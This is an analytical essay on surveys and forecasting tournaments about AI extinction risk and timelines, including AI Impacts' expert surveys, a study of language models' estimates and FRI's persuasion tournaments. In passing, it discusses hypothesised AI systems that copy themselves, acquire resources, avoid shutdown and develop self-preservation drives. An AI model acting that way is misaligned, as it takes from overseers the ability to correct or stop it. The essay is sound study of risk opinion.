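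All-things-considered answers don't have to converge, because people can defer to different groups. Aird's own all-things-considered answer to question 1 was 4%, well below the 14% he predicted for respondents who he thought knew much more than he did. He explained that he gave MIRI less than a third as much weight as the other organisations combined, and that he also deferred to people who don't study long-term AI risk. A MIRI researcher would presumably defer to different people. If everyone defers mostly to close colleagues, answers will converge within each organisation, but the differences between organisations will remain as large as before. A questionnaire would therefore need to say whose opinions to consider, or ask respondents whose they considered.

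People may also be unable to keep the two numbers apart. Commenters on Aird's post doubted that anyone could do so for long, because an opinion adopted out of deference gradually comes to feel like one's own. Asking for the impression first might help a little. Neither Bensinger nor Clarke's team told respondents which kind of answer to give, so the published figures from both surveys probably mix the two.

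## The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 2016 to 2024

The 2020 and 2021 surveys each reached a few dozen people who worked on AI risk. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI covers a far larger group, made up of researchers who have recently published at a leading AI venue, whatever their subject. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026 and presents answers given in December 2024.

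AI Impacts asked respondents how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Some respondents saw one of two slightly different wordings. Of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three versions, 51% put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

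### Why the median doubled

The median doubled in fourteen months, but the mean rose by only about 2 points, so researchers may not have become twice as worried. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalyses the 2023 answers to the same wording and finds a mean of 16.2%. If half the respondents saw this wording in 2024, as in 2023, and their answers were as spread out as before, the rise in the mean is about twice its standard error, and chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly one time in twenty.

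The median probably jumped because people like round numbers. If few researchers choose anything between 5% and 10%, the median stays at 5% until half of them give 10% or more, then jumps to 10%. In 2024, 51% did. If two in every hundred respondents had said 5% instead of 10%, the combined median would have fallen below 10%, most likely back to 5%.

The mean has its own weakness, because a minority of respondents largely determines it. Suppose the 49% who answered below 10% averaged 3%, and the 25% who answered from 10% up to 25% averaged 13%. The remaining 26% must then have averaged about 52% to produce the overall mean of 18.2%. On these guesses, about a quarter of the respondents account for almost three-quarters of the mean.

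### Who receives the survey, and which version

AI Impacts writes to every author at its chosen venues whose contact details it can find. In 2016 and 2022 these venues were the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) found that respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two, so the expansion doesn't explain the changes between 2022 and 2023.

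In 2023, about 15% of the roughly 20,000 people contacted took the survey. In 2024, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, or 10%. It then removed replies from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. According to Portfolio, the organisers warn that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less at these venues.

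AI Impacts assigns most questions to between 5% and 50% of respondents at random, so nobody answers the whole questionnaire. This allows it to ask more questions and test different wordings. For the extinction question, about half the respondents get the general wording quoted above, a quarter get a version that adds a deadline of a hundred years, and a quarter get a version that specifies human inability to control future AI systems as the cause.

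The 2023 medians were 5% for the general wording, 5% with the deadline and 10% for loss of control. These are inconsistent as probabilities, because a catastrophe caused by loss of control is one kind of AI catastrophe and can't be more likely than all kinds together. The staff surveys had a similar inconsistency, but their different organisers or different recipients might have explained it. Here the groups differ only by chance, so the wording is the likely cause. These medians also jump between round numbers, though, which may exaggerate the difference.

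### From three points to a curve

AI Impacts collects enough data from each respondent to measure individual uncertainty about arrival dates. The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts asks respondents to consider whether this is feasible, even if nobody adopts it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

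Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Half get the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90%, and estimate how many years it will take for HLMI to become that likely. The other half get fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimate how likely HLMI is by each. AI Impacts then fits each person's three points with a gamma distribution, a two-parameter curve that starts at zero in the present and has a long tail into the future.

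One respondent might give a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50 years. A gamma curve can pass very close to all three points, and it also fills in probabilities she never stated, such as about 24% within ten years. A second, much more sceptical respondent might give dates about four times as far away, reaching 50% after 80 years. AI Impacts averages the curves year by year. At 20 years she is at 50% and he is at about 10%, so the average is about 30%. The average reaches 50% after about 37 years, which would be the headline date for this two-person survey, even though she is at 78% by then and he is at 22%.

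The real survey works the same way. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues averaged 1,714 curves, and the average reached a probability of 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. This average is a linear pool, so its width combines individual uncertainty with disagreement. An analyst can separate the two here, unlike with the extinction question, because the data include each person's curve.

Individual respondents were very uncertain, and they also disagreed widely with each other. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 round, the median respondent gave the automation of all human labour a 10% chance within 50 years, 50% within 100 years and 90% within 200 years. A typical respondent's 10% and 90% dates were therefore roughly 150 years apart. The disagreement is clearer in the 2023 answers, where the middle half of respondents put the year by which the automation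 of all tasks or occupations was 50% likely between about 2045 and some time after 2120.

The shaded band around the average curve in the published graph is a confidence interval for the average, though readers can easily mistake it for a measure of the researchers' disagreement or uncertainty. The band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, and Grace and colleagues attribute this to a larger sample, not to convergence in the predictions. On the extinction question, the 1,321 answers in 2023 had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval for their mean extends only about 1.2 points either side. Quadrupling the sample would halve that interval even if the researchers disagreed just as much.

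AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) recommends summarizing the date forecasts with two points instead of the single year with a 50% chance. It suggests saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably will be (80%) by 2103, and reporting the central half of the individual responses separately as a measure of disagreement. The two-point summary is much better than a single year, but it still comes from a pooled curve, so the 55 years between the points mix individual uncertainty with disagreement between experts.

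### Fifty-six years between two similar questions

Other respondents get a question about occupations instead of tasks. It asks when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which AI Impacts calls "full automation of labour". Since occupations consist largely of tasks, one would expect the answers to be close to those for HLMI. They never have been:

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task | 50% chance of machines being able to do every occupation | Gap |
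|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap, but they mention two differences between the questions that might matter. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. And before respondents reach the occupations question, they have to predict when AI will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an existing job that they think will be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest jobs to automate may well lead them to give a later date. Respondents may also see a real difference between tasks and occupations that the organisers don't.

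The answer format also affects the estimates. In 2023, respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away. AI Impacts also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, and extrapolated from their answers. This method gave a median projection of 19 years, while direct questions gave 24 years for HLMI and 93 years for full automation of labour.

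Some of these differences may come from the fitted curves. Respondents asked about fixed years usually gave no probability for any date more than 50 years ahead, which in 2023 meant 2073. If a respondent was still below 50% at that point, the probabilities for later dates come from the gamma curve. That curve always reaches 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view that machines may never be able to do every job.

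It is therefore risky to treat the spread of the dates as a spread of beliefs. If everyone who got the tasks question in 2023 had answered 2047 and everyone who got the occupations question had answered 2116, an analyst who combined equal numbers of the two would find a standard deviation of about 35 years, even though everyone who saw the same question agreed. Real answers also vary a great deal within each version, but part of the variation in any combined set comes from the questionnaire rather than from disagreement.

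Changes between rounds are more trustworthy than the dates themselves because AI Impacts keeps the wording nearly identical. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and Grace and colleagues found a statistically significant fall when they looked only at respondents who were given fixed probabilities. Even the longer of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years from the whole 2022 sample. Researchers therefore expected HLMI sooner in 2023 than in 2022, whichever version of the question best reflects their beliefs.

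### Only one number for extinction

In all three wordings of its extinction question, AI Impacts asks respondents for a single probability, without a range or a rating of how sure they are. The survey therefore measures how high the estimates are and how much respondents disagree, but not how confident each respondent is in their estimate.

Researchers disagreed very widely in 2023, when the middle 90% of answers to the general wording ranged from 0% to 70%. We can use the variance identity for yes-or-no events to calculate how much of the total variance comes from disagreement. The mean of 16.2% gives a pooled variance of 0.162 × 0.838 ≈ 0.136. The standard deviation of 23 points gives a disagreement of 0.23² ≈ 0.053, or about 39% of the total. The other 61% is the average individual variance, which, as with any yes-or-no event, does not measure how firmly the researchers hold their estimates.

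### High hopes and dire concerns in the same person

In every round, AI Impacts has measured optimism with a separate question. Respondents consider the long-run effect of HLMI on humanity and divide 100% among five outcomes: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction). Here each person gives a whole distribution, which shows how unsure they are about the outcome but, again, not how firmly they hold each of the five numbers.

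The median answers in 2016 for the five outcomes, from best to worst, were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. These add up to only 80% because each median is the middle answer for one outcome, and a different person may have given it. There may be no respondent whose five answers were close to these medians. To measure optimism, an analyst should score each person's five answers and average the scores, or use the means, which add up to 100%.

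Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents in the 2023 round thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and they call these people net optimists. Of the net optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, while 59% of net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. About a third of all respondents (48% of 68%) were thus net optimists who saw a serious chance of something like extinction, and a newspaper could truthfully report that they expect AI to go well or that they fear a catastrophe.

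AI Impacts concludes from this that there are few confident optimists or pessimists, and that people with high hopes usually have dire concerns too. "Usually" is a little strong for the optimists, 52% of whom gave the extremely bad outcomes a probability below 5%, and fits the pessimists better.

"Net optimist" also depends only on which side gets more probability, not on how good or bad the outcomes are. Someone who puts 55% on a good outcome and 45% on an extremely bad one is a net optimist, but their expected score on the scale from −2 to +2 is 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35. The 68% is best read as the share of researchers who think AI is more likely to turn out well than badly. Those researchers could still think the risk is far too high to be worth taking.

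In 2024, AI Impacts again asked respondents which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. The median respondent therefore prefers the current pace, even though it is the least popular of the three answers. The share who wanted much slower development rose from 5% to 9%.

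A person's preferred pace doesn't follow directly from their p(doom). A researcher who fears extinction may still want faster progress because she expects AI to prevent other disasters or wants a particular country to get there first. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely might prefer a slower pace to protect people's jobs. Respondents were much less divided over safety research. In 2024, 72% wanted more or much more of it, which must include some of those who wanted faster development.

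### The same question put to 241 language models

In November 2026, Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, gave the general wording from the 2023 survey to 241 language models from 33 developers. He asked each model for a best estimate, the most likely cause, a short explanation and a 90% interval around the estimate, which AI Impacts does not request from the researchers it surveys. He repeated each query five times and averaged the answers.

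The models' estimates had a mean of 10.2% and a median of 10.0%. They were close together, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 researchers. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23.0 for the researchers. By the calculation above, disagreement makes up only about 2% of the models' pooled variance.

This comparison makes the models' answers look slightly less varied than they are, because averaging five answers removes some random variation, while each researcher answered only once. Kauk also reports how consistent the models were from one run to the next. Based on his figures, the standard deviation for single answers would be about 6 points, which is still only a quarter of the researchers' figure.

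Kauk split the models at the median release date, 5 March 2026. The newer models agreed more closely on their best estimates, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, compared with 5.5 among the older models. But they also gave higher upper bounds, while their best estimates and lower bounds were not reliably different from those of the older models. Their stated intervals therefore suggest that the newer models were less certain, though an observer who had only the best estimates, and took agreement as a sign of certainty, would have concluded the opposite.

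Kauk found a similar pattern when changing how much reasoning the models did before answering. The best estimate hardly moved, but compared with the medium setting, the upper bound was 2.7 points higher at the maximum setting and 1.5 points lower without reasoning. A survey that recorded only best estimates would have shown almost no effect from reasoning.

Zarnowitz and Lambros warned that economic forecasters may agree without being sure, and language models are an extreme case of this. Developers train the models on much the same text, which probably includes earlier rounds of this survey, and then train them further in similar ways. 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written.

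For the same reason, the 10% is not evidence about the actual risk. If 241 people repeated a figure they had all read in one newspaper article, their agreement would not make the figure any more reliable. More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the bottom of the price range to 13.2% for one at the top. This could as easily be due to differences in training or in the text the models absorbed as to more capable models understanding the danger better. Kauk cautions that model outputs are not beliefs.

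It's also unclear what the intervals mean. The model had to give two probabilities such that it was "90% confident the probability lies between them", but the prompt didn't name any evidence that might change the estimate. People given the same question would face the ambiguity Pearl described. Still, Kauk's prompt needed only one extra line to get the interval, and AI Impacts could add a better-worded version to its survey for a random subset of respondents.

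### Who did not answer, and how carefully the others did

The response rates were 15% and 10%, so most of the researchers who received the survey are missing from the results. When Grace posted *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that many AI researchers aren't very worried about AI and so may not have opened the survey. If those researchers would have given lower probabilities, the published figures are too high.

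AI Impacts replies that most people could not have known they would get questions about extinction. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction appears only on the third. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. AI Impacts also pays its respondents, which should attract some people with no interest in the subject.

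The 2023 survey's check on drop-outs is a good one. Suppose that the 5% who left before the end were the least worried 5%, and that another 5% of the least worried skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which in 2023 was still 5%. The 2024 median of 10% would fail the same check, because only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, which puts the 45th percentile below 10%. Three more respondents answering below 10% for every hundred surveyed would have brought the median below 10%. The response rate had also fallen by a third since the previous round. The 2024 results are decent evidence that the typical answer is between 5% and 10%, but not that it has risen to 10%.

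AI Impacts compared the people who answered in 2023 with those who didn't. Women replied at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they are only about a tenth of the researchers. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate. They gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate makes the published figures too low. These checks can't detect differences of opinion between researchers of the same sex and background who replied and those who didn't.

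Portfolio compares the results with a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. This is compatible with AI Impacts' figures, because a researcher can think extinction is 10% likely eventually and still be more concerned about misinformation, which is already here. AI Impacts adds that the other survey had a response rate of only 4%.

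Another criticism is that the respondents hadn't thought carefully about their numbers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, noticed that many people gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, while far fewer seemed extremely concerned. He writes that he would be extremely concerned if he believed 10%, and that he is extremely concerned. Similarly, in the 2024 answers, 51% gave at least 10%, but only 46% thought that powerful AI with badly chosen goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83% for the spread of false information.

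Different time frames explain part of this. The question about concern covers the next thirty years, while the general extinction question has no deadline, so a researcher who expects dangerous AI in 2090 could consistently give a high probability of extinction and report little concern. But the averaged forecast in the same round puts HLMI in 2042, well within thirty years, so this can't be the whole explanation for many respondents. Some of them probably didn't connect the two answers.

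AI Impacts also raises the possibility that people who rarely deal in probabilities say 5% when they mean something closer to 0.01%. At least one researcher in twenty answered 0%, so some did report a negligible risk. The mistake would also affect the median much more than the mean. If a fifth of the 2023 respondents had said 5% but meant practically zero, correcting their answers would lower the mean by only one percentage point, from 16.2% to 15.2%, but the median would fall below 5%.

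The most useful check is the median among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which was also 5% in 2023. The lowest option for amount of thought reads, in part, "I can't remember thinking about this". AI Impacts argues, reasonably, that these people would hardly have spent fifteen minutes on the survey because of a strong concern about extinction, so worried researchers being keener to take part cannot explain the result.

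The same finding makes the worry about casual answers harder to dismiss. If people who have barely considered the question give the same median as everyone else, 5% may be a judgement that researchers reach quickly and keep on reflection, or it may just be the number they choose to mean "unlikely but not ridiculous". Researchers who had reached a judgement should still say 5% after a week of study, but those who only meant "unlikely" might say almost anything.

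## Forecasting tournaments and the gap between experts and superforecasters

Respondents spend about fifteen minutes on the AI Impacts survey, so their answers can't show whether their estimates would change with longer study. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, pays people to work on their estimates for weeks or months and to argue with others who disagree. Some are experts, and others are *superforecasters*, who made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly about politics and economics. If people disagree about AI risk because they haven't thought about it or haven't heard the other side, months of argument ought to bring their estimates closer together.

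### The 2022 tournament

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. These two figures are probably swapped, because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

Participants refined their individual forecasts by working in teams over four stages. In their recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers promised to team superforecasters with experts and asked for explanations that would persuade others to change their views. FRI gave prizes for the best explanations. Participants could argue with each other directly, whereas people in a Delphi study usually see only a summary of the group's answers.

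The tournament asked about two outcomes. In a catastrophe, AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction includes any case in which AI reduces the population below 5,000. The medians were:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
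| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about 8 times the superforecasters'. The ratio was 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030. By this measure, the two groups disagreed much more about the near future than about the whole century.

Hadshar gives only medians for each group, but we can infer something about the spread from a second set of figures. After the tournament, 78 of the 88 superforecasters filled in another survey. The median of their tournament forecasts for extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, compared with 0.38% for all 88. Even if the ten missing people had all been above the median, leaving them out would have lowered it only to the original 45th percentile. The forecasts must therefore have been widely spread in proportional terms, since the 50th percentile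 was at least 1.7 times the 45th.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum calculated from the tournament's data that, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the extinction estimates were about one in a million and 37%. The medians can't confirm these figures, but the low end is believable because one of the sceptics in FRI's follow-up study initially estimated the risk at one in a billion. If the sample was the 117 superforecasters and AI experts in the table, the seven who answered zero are 6% of it, and including them would make the 5th percentile zero. Only five or six people in that sample would have been above 37%. The range also combines two groups with very different medians, so it overstates the disagreement within either group.

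### Rewarding people for predicting one another

FRI could not reward anyone in 2022 for being right about 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) proposes handling such questions with *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' judgements. FRI used it in the tournament for every question about a year after 2030. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say, and those who predicted these answers best received the highest scores. The method is meant to make participants think carefully about the question, since they have to guess what other careful people will conclude.

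This gave FRI far more predictions of opinion than the handful of guesses that Bensinger collected in 2021. The superforecasters predicted opinion more accurately than the experts, and within both groups the best predictors gave lower estimates of risk. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters, 16 people, had a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction by 2100. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts had a median of 0.24%, lower than the 0.38% for all superforecasters, but this group had only five people.

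If skill at predicting other people indicates skill at predicting events, these results are a reason to trust the lower estimates. Hadshar reports some evidence that the two skills are correlated over short periods, but it is unclear whether this holds over long ones. She also notes that the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts, and that the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small social group who have discussed forecasts with each other a lot, so they may just know their friends' opinions.

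The scoring rule may also favour people with typical views. Many people assume that others think as they do. A participant who did so would score well if her own estimate was near the two medians and badly if it was 40%, however good her reasons. This can't fully explain the results, because the best predictors' own estimates were well below both medians. But it makes a high score weaker evidence of good judgement than a record of predicting events.

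### Little movement after four months

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. Participants disagreed about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, whether it could reach the millions of people who live in remote places, and whether anyone would put AI in charge of critical systems.

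A difference over dates explains some of the gap. In the later survey, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as much, exists by 2070:

| Median estimate of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9 | 1.8 points |
| By 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 | 5 points |
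| By 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 | 4 points |

Under the assumption, the ratio between the groups' estimates falls from 9 to 6, and to 2.3 with another century added, but the difference in percentage points more than doubles. The comparison is imperfect because the later survey asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to cause it.

Critics thought the tournament had not properly tested whether argument helps. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggested that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. Another participant said he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and a third said that teams became less active as the tournament went on. FRI designed a second study partly to answer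 these complaints.

### Eight weeks with people who disagree

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this follow-up, which ran in April and May 2023. FRI recruited eleven sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 below 1%. It also recruited eleven concerned participants whom it expected to put that probability above 10%. Open Philanthropy staff had recommended most of them. FRI paid both groups by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31.

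The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts, including one from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. In a final survey, each group described the other side's best arguments much as that side did. Ignorance of the arguments is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap, though none of this proves deep understanding.

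They answered a question about an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, which FRI defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years:

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001–3% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4–65% | 2.4–55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points but only by about 8% in log-odds. Little of even this narrowing came from argument. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

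The sceptics' final forecasts were within 2 percentage points of each other, while the concerned participants' forecasts were spread over more than 50. In log-odds, however, the gap between the most and least worried sceptics was almost twice the gap between the two groups' medians. The highest sceptic forecast was just below the lowest concerned forecast, so the large gap between the medians partly reflects how FRI chose the groups.

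### Looking for questions that would settle it

FRI asked participants to find *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk by 2100. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising questions and about an hour on each of four. For each question, they estimated how likely the answer was to be "yes" and, if it was, how likely they would then consider the catastrophe.

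The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. A "yes" would worry the sceptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations, and a "no" would reassure the concerned participants. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

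There is a mathematical reason why good cruxes are hard to find. Suppose a concerned forecaster is at 25% and a sceptic at 1%, and both give a 20% chance to a "yes". The concerned forecaster would move to 45% after a "yes" and to 20% after a "no", and the sceptic would move to 3% or 0.5%. The gap would then be either 42 points or 19.5, and the expected gap is

**(0.2 × 42) + (0.8 × 19.5) = 24 points,**

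exactly what it is now. Each person's possible revisions have to average out to the current estimate, so if they agree on how likely a "yes" is, they can't expect the answer to bring them closer on average.

Now suppose that they disagree about how likely a "yes" is, and the concerned forecaster gives it 60% while the sceptic gives it 10%. After a "yes", the concerned forecaster would move to 35% and the sceptic to 5.5%, a gap of 29.5 points. After a "no", they would move to 10% and 0.5%, a gap of 9.5 points. If the chance of a "yes" is the average of their two probabilities, 35%, the expected gap is 16.5 points, almost a third smaller than their current gap. A good crux is therefore a question on which the two sides expect different answers and both think the answer matters.

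FRI's result suggests that the groups had few such questions before 2030. The tournament had already shown that experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term AI developments, though not always. For example, the superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030.

However, the 5% is the contribution of one question, so everything up to 2030 together could explain more of the gap. FRI never asked what participants would think if several answers came out the same way. We can't add up the separate contributions, because the questions overlap. For example, AI systems are more likely to be able to copy themselves in a world where they seek power. The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about research on making AI systems safe, while the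 sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power.

Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. In its summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute thinks the question was more likely informative because such a change would indicate surprising new information than because participants follow their friends. Neither the study nor the staff surveys can distinguish between these explanations.

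### Closer together over a thousand years

The sceptics and the concerned participants both thought AI would probably exceed humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88% respectively. But when FRI asked by what year AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics' median was 2450 and the concerned participants' was 2045.

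The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. They also thought that killing everyone would be difficult and would require many separate things to go wrong. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when large mammals died out after humans reached new continents. They thought many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. A forecaster's estimate depends heavily on which outcome she treats as the default, and no test result before 2030 is likely to settle which default is correct.

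When FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the groups nearly agreed. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned participants 40%, that AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being. FRI changed the period and the outcomes together, so it isn't clear how much each change narrowed the gap. When FRI kept the end date at 2100 and asked about the deaths of more than 60% of humanity, the medians were still 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned participants, so the longer period probably contributed a good deal.

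A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% may therefore expect a future almost as bad as the concerned participants do, but much later. Several sceptics said their estimates were worryingly high, and one called a 1% risk high. In the 2022 tournament, FRI asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among different risks, and both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. However, Hadshar reports that superforecasters put nuclear risk ahead of AI in their final answers about how to allocate a $50 billion budget from scratch.

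### Familiarity with the arguments

FRI's sceptics had read a great deal about AI risk, but most AI researchers haven't. Field studied whether experts' knowledge of AI risk was related to how much they worried about it. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers among his 111 respondents came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

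Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements instead of giving probabilities, and their answers formed two clusters. Respondents in the first cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AI systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a system that misbehaved, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. Respondents in the second saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent. They expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

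Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain AI safety terms. One was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to survive and gain control. Most respondents (63%) had at most heard of it, and those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (correlation −0.23). The difference was larger for *scalable oversight*, which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew this term, 15% thought that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

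A correlation of −0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion, and a few safety researchers could have produced the whole correlation. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers gave "catastrophic risks are overstated" an average of 1.57, while academics gave it 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Every average that Field reports for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so there were probably seven of them. If they were about two standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, the correlation would be about −0.23 even if familiarity made no difference among the other researchers. A gap that large is plausible, because 70% of the academics had at most heard of the term. Field could check this by calculating the correlation among academics alone.

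The direction of causation is also unclear, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field tried to test this by randomly assigning respondents one of four short texts, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance. A few minutes of reading may be too weak a test. FRI's sceptics spent 80 hours, which is a stronger test, and their median barely moved. But FRI had chosen people whose estimates were still below 1% after the tournament, which excluded anyone the arguments had already persuaded.

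### A standing panel of experts

Later work by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) shows how much the gap depends on whom FRI counts as an expert. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts who receive new questions every month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. FRI's *Wave 2* (2025) lists the professions of the 277 experts who answered that round: 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. FRI's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between these professions and few between experts and superforecasters, though the experts expected more AI progress where the two groups differed.

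The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) keeps the same panel, so it can tell whether people have changed their minds. AI Impacts invites a new sample each time, so its medians can move because different people answered. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that the eighth round repeated a question from the first round in 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040.

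For dates and quantities, each panelist estimates the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. In the ninth round, for example, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. The six-year gap between the first and last dates is a measure of individual uncertainty, but it leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the distribution. AI Impacts partly covers these by asking for the 10th and 90th percentiles.

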